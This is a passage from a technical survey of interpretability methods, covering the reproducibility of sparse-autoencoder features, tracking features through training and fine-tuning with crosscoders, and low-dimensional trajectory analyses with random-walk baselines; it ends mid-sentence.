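Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

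#### A case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features. Small SAEs recover the most common of these, and larger SAEs also recover rarer ones. They tested the theory on embeddings from two models that each turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features.

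Some broad features also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew, then reappeared as it grew further. A feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized SAEs, which had separate features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", but the largest SAE had both the broad feature and the narrow ones. The drop in accuracy disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more features at once (a higher $k$), so setting $k$ too low may cause at least some of the splitting.

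Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream of a language model, so these results do not refute theirs. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their own predictions there. Their theory also requires that features do not always occur together, the same condition that removes the ambiguity in the three-dimensional example.

#### Smaller dictionaries reappear more reliably

Peng and colleagues retrained SAEs of three sizes from a new seed, and the share of features with a match fell as the dictionary grew. The smallest dictionary in any reported test of this kind had 15 features. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used it to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's chain of thought into types. They averaged the activations over each sentence, trained the SAE from five seeds, and found that, on average, 14 of the 15 features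 matched between two runs.

| Study | Activations | Features in the dictionary | Share matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B, averaged over sentences | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | about 75% |
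| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m, MLP output | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | 30% |

All four studies used a cosine cutoff of 0.7 but differ in almost everything else, so comparisons within one study are safer. Even within Peng and colleagues' study, dictionary size may not explain the whole decline, because they used $k = 32$ for the two smaller dictionaries and $k = 64$ for the largest. Paulo and Belrose found that raising $k$ reduces the overlap between seeds.

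A larger dictionary can be more or less stable than a smaller one. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% to 8.8% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. In layer 7 of a version of Pythia-160m, the share rose from 6.2% to 46.8%.

The number of matched features can also grow while their share of the dictionary falls. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, the number rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856. A large dictionary therefore gives researchers more reproducible features in total, but each feature is less likely to reappear than one in a small dictionary. Small dictionaries are much coarser, however. Fifteen features can separate kinds of reasoning step, but they cannot represent every country that a prompt might mention.

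### More training and other types of SAE

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2.2% of the features in a BatchTopK SAE matched those of its reference by Paulo and Belrose's test. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% matched.

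Dropping the cosine cutoff and requiring only that the two pairings give the same partner raises the figure at 5 million tokens to 66.6%. This looser agreement is weak evidence that a feature has reappeared. In one example from a ReLU SAE, a feature for medical words was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show also have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. The SAEs probably began from the same weights, and some features may be paired for that reason.

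Longer training makes features depend less on the random seed, but some dependence remains. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% when they trained on 10 billion tokens.

The type of SAE makes a larger difference. With about the same number of active features, 81.0% of a ReLU SAE's features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52.2% and 9.8% for a TopK SAE. But the ReLU SAE explained only 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for TopK. JumpReLU gave a better trade-off between stability and variance explained. One JumpReLU SAE explained 90.2% of the variance with 3.8% of its features unstable, while a TopK SAE that explained the same amount had 11.8% unstable.

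Researchers can also select for stability directly. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly as much variance. This method requires training several SAEs to obtain one. Some of the selected features became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions contribute to reconstruction.

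### SAEs on models with random weights

A feature could be easy to describe, and perhaps easy to find again, simply because it reflects the text. To examine this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). Some of these versions had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced each trained matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

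Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe what activated them. The language model then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, descriptions of features from random weights scored about as well as those from trained weights, but the gap was wider in smaller models. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a word had no consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

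In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in random models they mostly remained tied to one token or a few. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing about the word, so a good description is weak evidence that training produced the feature.

Reappearance across seeds is a better test than description scores, at least in GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, and unstable features dominated across a wide range of cosine cutoffs. Feature descriptions could still score highly. The drop in stability counts against the worry that features reflecting only the text would recur in every seed. But the result comes from one small model and one type of SAE, so researchers who report stable features should repeat the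 control on the model they study.

### What a non-unique dictionary is good for

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way, but that its features are not a complete list of those the model uses. Different SAEs can accurately describe the same activation. In the three-dimensional example, both SAEs describe (4, 1, 4) exactly, and a researcher could use either to detect or change what the model represents. Anyone who only needs to monitor or steer one fixed model can keep using one dictionary that works.

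This defence does not extend to claims about what a model lacks. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so check, for example, that it will never lie. But if one dictionary has no feature for deception, a larger dictionary or one trained with another seed might still contain it. The defence also does not support claims that a mechanism consists only of certain features, since another dictionary might divide the same mechanism differently.

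Researchers who want to name a particular feature can train a few more SAEs and report how often it reappears. If it rarely does, they can test whether the subspace around it reappears instead.

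## Following features through training and fine-tuning

When a feature from one checkpoint has no match at the next, either the model has changed or the new dictionary has divided the activations differently. Researchers have tried three ways to follow features despite this ambiguity: training a separate dictionary for each version of the model and matching features afterwards, carrying one dictionary forward from checkpoint to checkpoint, and training a single dictionary on several checkpoints at once.

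### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) used separate dictionaries on small one-layer models. They trained a base model on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on short stories. They also merged the two fine-tuned models by interpolating between their weights.

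For each of the four models, they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the MLP activations. They recorded every feature's activations on 3 million tokens of text and correlated them between models. They counted two features as the same if their correlation exceeded 0.8.

Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6%, had a match in either fine-tuned model. The merged model had 1,210 features that matched one in a fine-tuned model. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 first appeared during fine-tuning. A feature for variable assignment survived in all four models, but one for Python's "except" clauses did not, since its closest match in the Lua model had a correlation of only 0.41.

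It is unclear how much of this loss came from fine-tuning. Retraining the SAE on the unchanged base model and applying the same cutoff would give a baseline, since some features would fail to match there too. The SAEs were also trained on different mixtures of text, because each one's training data included the data of the models it descended from.

### Carrying one dictionary forward

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, avoid matching with a method called SAE-Track. On Pythia-410M, it works as follows:

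1. Train an SAE from random weights on the first checkpoint, using 300 million tokens.
2. Use the finished SAE as the starting point for the next checkpoint, and train it on that checkpoint's activations with 5 million tokens (15 million from the fifth update onwards).
3. Repeat, and treat entry 9,000 in every SAE as the same feature.

Their schedule covers 57 checkpoints with about 1.1 billion tokens. Training each SAE from scratch with 300 million tokens would take about 17 billion.

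The method relies on activations changing slowly. Xu and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent changes an activation by at most $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ bounds the size of the gradient and $L$ bounds how sensitive the activation is to the weights. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between neighbouring checkpoints is 1,000 times looser. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but Pythia's developers used Adam.

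Features for single tokens were present from the first checkpoint, while features for broader concepts formed later. To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that most strongly activated a feature at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint $t$, they compared how similar the model's activations were on these tokens and on random ones:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}_{\text{top tokens}}(t) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}_{\text{random}}(t)$$

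For most features, this difference changed gradually. Some features also became more selective. One at first responded to "firm" in any sense, including "a firm threat", but by the end its strongest examples were all about companies.

The features' directions also changed. Their cosine similarity with their final directions was low early on, rose quickly and then levelled off. Many directions kept drifting after the features' meanings had settled, so a researcher who matched checkpoints by direction alone could lose track of a feature whose meaning hadn't changed. Some of this drift could come from the SAE rather than the model. Training the SAE for longer on an unchanged checkpoint would show how far the directions move from SAE training alone.

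SAE-Track gives a feature an index that persists, much like a neuron's, but the same index can come to represent something else. Some features shifted from one token to another during training, and Xu and colleagues say the method isn't meant for strict tracking. They saw the same overall pattern of formation when they worked backwards from the final checkpoint. This makes the pattern less likely to be a product of the direction in which they worked, but it doesn't show that any particular index followed one feature throughout.

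Researchers have also reused dictionaries after fine-tuning. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) starts from a text model's SAE and adapts it to a version of the model that can also process images. This approach assumes that the extra training changes individual features rather than rotating the whole residual stream.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single list of features from several checkpoints or models. Researchers run every checkpoint on the same token $x$ and record an activation vector $a^c(x)$ from each checkpoint $c$. The crosscoder combines these vectors into one value per feature, then uses a separate decoder to rebuild each checkpoint's vector:

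$$f(x) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,a^c(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^c(x) = b^c_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^c$$

Its standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert a^c(x) - \hat{a}^c(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^c \rVert$$

Feature $i$ has one value $f_i(x)$ shared across all checkpoints, but a separate direction vector $d_i^c$ at each checkpoint $c$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i^c$, called the decoder norm, because the crosscoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the direction vectors. The penalty also pushes the norm towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help with reconstruction. Researchers therefore interpret a norm near zero as a sign that the feature is absent at that checkpoint.

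Here are two features in a two-dimensional example:

| Checkpoint | Feature A | Norm of A | Feature B | Norm of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Middle | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Final | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Feature A emerges and feature B vanishes. On a token where A has the value 2, it adds nothing to the early reconstruction, (0.6, 0.8) to the middle one and (2, 0) to the final one. A's direction also changes between the middle and final checkpoints, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.6.

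Only the ratios between a feature's norms are informative, because halving all of A's values and doubling its vectors would leave the loss unchanged. *Learning to Read Out* notes the same property in its own crosscoder. To compare two checkpoints, researchers often divide the feature's norm at the second by the sum of its norms at both. For A, the result is 1 for the early and final checkpoints and 0.67 for the middle and final ones.

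*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* objects that a shared decoder would average away changes in a feature's direction. The crosscoder above has a separate decoder for each checkpoint, so it can represent such changes. It cannot easily represent a change in which tokens activate a feature, because the feature has the same activation on a given token at every checkpoint.

### When features form in Pythia

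Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using one middle layer of each model. They took 20 of these checkpoints from the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, when they expected the fastest changes.

They first tested whether the decoder norm indicates a feature's presence. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the feature was active. The classifier's error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the norm, so features with larger norms were usually easier to read from the activations. This supports using the norm to measure presence, but a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

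Some features existed in the randomly initialised model and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and they usually lasted. Ge and colleagues report that most were present in over 60% of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum, since a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never vanished would be present in 21 of the 32, or 66%. Around the same step, most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions. They then rotated more slowly, consistent with the drift that Xu and colleagues found.

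#### Two learning phases

The training loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, even though few of these features have formed. Ge and colleagues think the model is mainly learning how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its predictions quickly come to match these frequencies, and its loss approaches the level achievable from the frequencies alone. The researchers call this period the statistical learning phase, and the period after it the feature learning phase.

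As further evidence, they measured how much of the space each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, while two features of equal length that point in opposite directions score 1/2 each. In Pythia-160M, the total score fell, then rose to about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initial features were compressed to make room for new ones.

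#### Complex features come later

Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme that appears in varied contexts). More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309, so complexity accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing.

Features with known functions appeared in a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Tigges and colleagues, however, saw induction *heads* form in smaller Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000. The studies used different models, and Ge and colleagues looked at only one layer, but the comparison suggests that when an ability appears to emerge may depend on the unit used to measure it.

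### From presence to use

A feature's norm does not show whether the feature helps with a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured each feature's indirect effect at each checkpoint. They estimated how much setting the feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, and turned the estimates into shares:

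$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, its relative indirect effects (RelIE) are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed markedly. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed steady. The features behind it kept changing:

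| Pythia feature responds to | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular word endings tended to become less important, while features for grammatical categories became more important. Many of the most important features were the same at the 4-billion-token and 286-billion-token checkpoints, but others mattered at only one of them. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

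In BLOOM, a feature that detects the main verb in English mattered mostly at 6 billion training tokens. A feature for relative pronouns in five languages mattered almost equally at 6, 55 and 341 billion. By the last checkpoint, the languages shared more of their ten most important features for number agreement, especially languages written in the Latin script. Most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages detected only punctuation or brackets.

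RelIE does not measure how large an effect is, so Bayazit and colleagues first select features with large effects. It also discards the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at both, as if its role had stayed the same.

### How a shared feature can look exclusive to one model

Crosscoders can also compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. A feature with almost no norm in the base model then looks like something the model learned during fine-tuning. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the standard sparsity penalty often makes features look new when they aren't.

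They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and should contribute a vector of length 0.3 to the base model and 1 to the chat model. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a norm $d$ to minimise

$$(a - d)^2 + \lambda d$$

where $a$ is the correct length. The solution is $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the chat norm becomes 0.7 and the base norm becomes zero. The feature now looks exclusive to the chat model, and its contribution to the base model ends up in the reconstruction error.

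The second is latent decoupling ("latent" is another name for a dictionary feature). A crosscoder can represent a concept that both models share with one feature that has norm 1 in each. At an activation of 3, the penalty is $3\lambda(1+1) = 6\lambda$. The crosscoder could instead use two features with the same direction, one with norm 1 only in the base model and the other with norm 1 only in the chat model. If both have an activation of 3, the penalty is $3\lambda + 3\lambda$, which is also $6\lambda$. The loss doesn't favour the shared feature, even though splitting the concept makes it look as if fine-tuning had replaced one feature with another.

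To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model and asked how well it could explain the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}} - a^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

They computed $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. To tell the two problems apart, they repeated the test on the crosscoder's errors to detect shrinkage and on its reconstructions to detect decoupling.

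In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. To fix this, Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK's limit on the number of active features. This removes the direct pressure to shrink norms, and a concept split into two features now counts twice toward the limit. Most of the features that then looked exclusive to the chat model passed the test.

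They also tested whether these features cause chat behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. They split the 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK features into two halves by relative norm. For the first few tokens of a response, adding the half with higher norms reduced the difference by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, features with higher relative norms did not reduce the difference more than those with lower norms.

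Even with BatchTopK, the reconstruction errors still contained much of the information about chat behaviour, particularly over full responses. Minder and colleagues also cannot tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or changed when an existing one activates.

The same artefacts could affect studies of pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues describe a loss with the standard penalty, and RelIE would not correct this, because a feature whose vector has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint also has no measured effect there. Ge and colleagues use a different penalty that still includes decoder norms. Their classifier test is somewhat reassuring, since information about features with small norms was usually hard to find in the activations too.

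### What a common list assumes

A crosscoder is built on the assumption that its checkpoints share a list of features, and that each feature responds to the same tokens at every checkpoint where it exists. If this were badly wrong, the crosscoder should reconstruct activations much worse than separate SAEs for each checkpoint. Ge and colleagues found that it reconstructed them about as well at every Pythia checkpoint they used.

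Good reconstruction is not conclusive, because a large dictionary can represent the same concept with different features at different periods of training. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all responded to long passages of repeated text, each at a different stage of training. At almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one feature represented this concept, so a researcher who looked only at the norms would wrongly conclude that the model had repeatedly lost one feature and learned another. Larger dictionaries divided the concept among more entries. Ge and colleagues consider such cases rare. Before reporting that a feature has vanished, researchers can check whether another feature with a similar direction and meaning replaces it.

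Features that a crosscoder labels as shared may also have little in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. For many supposedly shared features, the two models' decoder directions had a cosine near zero. The paper concludes that the standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. This could be right, but separately trained models have nearly arbitrary residual-stream coordinates, so even a truly shared feature could have unrelated directions in the two models. Low cosines are also ambiguous within one training run, given that the directions of Pythia's features changed sharply around step 1,000.

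A better test would be to train a separate SAE on each model or checkpoint and check whether each SAE has a feature that responds to the same text. This matters most when the models were not trained from the same base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for example, compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which do not share a training run, so its crosscoder cannot rely on continuity between them.

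### The cost of a shared dictionary

Tracking features with a crosscoder takes much more computation than tracking neurons or heads, which researchers can read directly at every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has an encoder and a decoder for each of 32 checkpoints, and each of these maps between 768 activation dimensions and 98,304 features. Together they have about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model. They trained it on 800 million tokens, and running these through all 32 checkpoints is equivalent to running 25.6 billion tokens through one. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

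Comparing fewer checkpoints takes less compute. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that a crosscoder for a billion-parameter model takes about 6 hours on one A100 GPU with two checkpoints, and 12 hours with three. They still have to choose the checkpoints in advance, and could miss a feature that appears and vanishes between them.

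## Low-dimensional trajectories of activity and of training

A crosscoder gives researchers thousands of features to track. In a trajectory analysis, researchers instead reduce the state of the whole network to a few coordinates and track how these change, without identifying the neurons, heads or features behind the changes.

"Trajectory" can refer to two different paths. A trajectory of activity is the path of an activation vector during a single run of the model, with the weights fixed, such as the residual stream at successive layers or tokens. A trajectory of training is the path of the model itself over the whole of training, as its weights change, and is described by the weights or predictions at successive checkpoints. If one of these trajectories is low-dimensional, the other need not be.

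### Principal components and the participation ratio

Researchers usually find the coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA). Suppose they have recorded $n$ states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a long list of numbers. They subtract the average state $\bar{x}$ and compute the covariance matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (x_t - \bar{x})(x_t - \bar{x})^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are the principal components, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along component $k$. The first component is the direction in which the states vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Projecting every state onto the first two or three components gives a path that can be plotted.

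The participation ratio turns the variances into an effective number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give $10^2/(64+1+1) = 1.52$. Three equal variances give 3, and a single nonzero variance gives 1.

Another common measure of dimensionality is the number of components needed to reach 95% of the variance. In the example, the first two components hold only 90%, so this number is 3. The same data can have 1.5 dimensions or 3, depending on the measure. The number of recorded states also limits the dimensionality, since $n$ states span at most $n-1$ dimensions.

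PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not reflect their importance to the model. For example, some coordinates of the residual stream have extreme values, and these could dominate the first principal component even though they seem to be a by-product of the optimiser.

### A random walk also looks low-dimensional

When most of the variance lies on the first component, it is tempting to conclude that the network follows a simple path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a path with no structure at all gives much the same result. Their basic model is a point that takes one independent random step after another:

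$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost at right angles to each other, so the walk enters a new dimension every time it moves. Yet for a long walk, the share of variance on component $k$ approaches

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component therefore holds about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The participation ratio follows from these shares, because the sum of $1/k^4$ over all $k$ is $\pi^4/90$:

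$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_k \rho_k^2} = \frac{\pi^4}{36}\cdot\frac{90}{\pi^4} = 2.5$$

The walk looks low-dimensional because each position is the sum of all the steps so far. Positions therefore change gradually, moving far only over many steps, and a few directions capture most of this slow change.

In a high-dimensional random walk of $n$ steps, the coordinate on principal component $k$ follows the curve $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, so a smooth curve in such a plot is not evidence that the network is doing anything orderly.

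Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, over 150,000 training steps. The variances generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first component accounted for more of the variance, particularly late in training. They describe the result as a random walk with a large drift. Chance doesn't explain the drift, but any network that makes steady progress would show some.

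The same problem affects activity across layers, because the residual stream is also a running sum. Suppose that each of Pythia-160m's 12 layers added a vector of the same length, at right angles to all the others. The first principal component of the stream's 13 states, counting the one before the first layer, would hold 61% of the variance, and the participation ratio would be 2.4. Researchers who find a low-dimensional path through the layers should therefore compare it with a random path that has the same number of steps and similar step sizes.

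Researchers can also analyse the steps instead of the positions. The steps of a random walk are independent of each other, so 1,000 of them in a large enough space have a participation ratio near 1,000, compared with 2.5 for the positions.

### Stable activity from changing neurons

Neuroscientists turned to trajectories partly because individual neurons were hard to track over time. Gallego and colleagues (2020) found stable population dynamics after aligning recordings from different days, even though the recorded neurons had changed.

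Related work in mice supports a more qualified version of this claim, in which the population is more stable than its neurons but not constant. Over days and weeks, activity in sensorimotor cortex can drift while the animal's behaviour stays the same. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed long recordings from posterior parietal cortex and found that the drift was much more constrained than chance would predict. This made it easier to read the animal's behaviour from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, but part of the drift still made any fixed set of weights steadily less accurate.

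Xia, Marks and colleagues (2021), in *Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity with gain variability*, showed mice the same film clips over several weeks. Neurons in visual cortex responded in brief episodes whose timing stayed the same but whose strength changed from week to week. Episodes of the same neuron could change independently, so Xia and colleagues consider the episode, rather than the neuron, the basic unit of this change. They still extracted a stable one-dimensional representation from the whole population.

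The activity of individual neurons can be stable too. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* tracked neurons in the motor cortex of mice for more than a month after the animals' performance levelled off. The average squared difference between a neuron's activity patterns in different sessions was 0.02, compared with 0.118 when the researchers shifted the trials in time.

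These findings may conflict partly because it is difficult to tell whether two recordings come from the same cell. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* notes that intermittent electrical recordings can lose track of neurons between days, while the calcium indicators used in imaging may interfere with the cells. Interpretability researchers don't have this problem within one training run, because each neuron's index identifies it exactly. The neuroscience case for trajectories is therefore weaker within a run than for comparisons between seeds.

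#### Fixed points in recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so the path of its state can itself explain a computation. Sussillo and Barak (2013) studied such networks through their fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged.

A network with one unit and the update $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$ has three fixed points, at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. Small deviations from 0 grow, while states near either of the other two move towards it. If an input pushes the state slightly above 0, the state therefore settles at 0.96, or at −0.96 if the push is slightly below. The fixed points alone explain how the network stores the sign of its input.

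Transformers are harder to explain in this way. Each layer has different weights, so there is no single update to analyse. Attention can read every earlier position, so the state at one token doesn't determine the state at the next. A cluster of points in a plot of a transformer's activations is therefore not necessarily a fixed point.

### Aligning two sets of axes

The principal components of two recordings are different directions in different spaces, so researchers have to align them before they can compare the paths:

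1. Record both systems under the same conditions, such as the same movements or the same prompts.
2. Reduce each recording to $k$ principal components, which gives two tables, $X_A$ and $X_B$, with one row for each moment and $k$ columns.
3. Find the rotation that brings one table as close as possible to the other:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert X_A R - X_B \rVert^2$$

4. Apply the rotation to data that played no part in choosing it, and measure how well the paths agree.

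Suppose path A visits (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), while path B visits (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Their second states are at right angles, but rotating A by 90 degrees makes the paths identical. When a subspace reappears in a second model without the individual SAE features, a similar rotation could reveal what the two models share.

Canonical correlation analysis can also stretch and skew the axes, which makes spurious matches easier. If each path has ten time points and the researcher keeps nine or more independent components, this method can align any two such paths perfectly.

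Keeping fewer components doesn't remove the problem. The random-walk result implies that two long, unrelated walks follow the same cosine curves on their leading components, apart from sign. A rotation can correct the signs, so the walks would seem to match almost perfectly. Testing on held-out time points would not help, because the curves match there too.

A better test, which two unrelated random walks would fail, compares paths across prompts. Researchers can choose the rotation on one set of prompts, then check whether model A's path on a new prompt is closer to model B's path on that prompt than to B's paths on other prompts.

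### The path of a chain of thought

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 chains of thought from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on tasks in law, science, code and mathematics. It represents each chain as a path consisting of the final layer's activation vectors $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T$ at successive tokens.

For legal tasks, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. The paths also became more alike in direction, with the average cosine between their overall displacements, $h_T - h_0$, and the mean displacement rising from 0.72 to 0.94. For science, the number of components barely changed (237 and 235), and for mathematics it was 501 in both models. Anderson calls the change in law "crystallization" and concludes that scale reorganises reasoning differently in different domains.

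This conclusion rests on one pair of models, which differ in release as well as size. The value 501 appears three times, so the analysis may have had a ceiling. If so, the apparent lack of change in mathematics could be an artefact. The paths are low-dimensional only by some measures. An estimate of their *local* dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring points, was about 20 to 25 in every domain for both models.

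Anderson also reports a "universal oscillatory signature" in the steps between consecutive tokens, $v_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$. The average cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in every domain and at both sizes. Anderson suggests that attention and MLP blocks push the state in opposing directions.

A simpler explanation doesn't require opposing mechanisms. If the states were independent random points, $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$ would still share the state $h_{t+1}$, with a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other. Each step would have twice the variance of a single state, so the expected cosine would be −1/2. If the correlation were 0.2 between states one token apart, 0.04 between states two tokens apart, and so on, the cosine would be −0.4. Such a weak correlation would not be surprising, because the final layer's state helps to determine the next token, which often differs greatly from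 the one before.

Another experiment is more informative because it tests a prediction. Anderson trained a small network to predict the final state of a legal chain of thought from its first state and first step. Answers decoded from the predicted state were correct on 63.6% of held-out examples, about 10 percentage points above the baselines. The decoding used a separately trained adapter rather than the model's own output layer, so the result shows that the start of the path contains some information about the answer, but not that the model could skip the steps in between.

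### Following one behavioural direction

Researchers can also choose a single coordinate in advance. Persona vectors, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them, are directions in the residual stream that represent character traits. Starting from a description of a trait in ordinary language, an automatic procedure collects activations with and without the trait and subtracts the averages:

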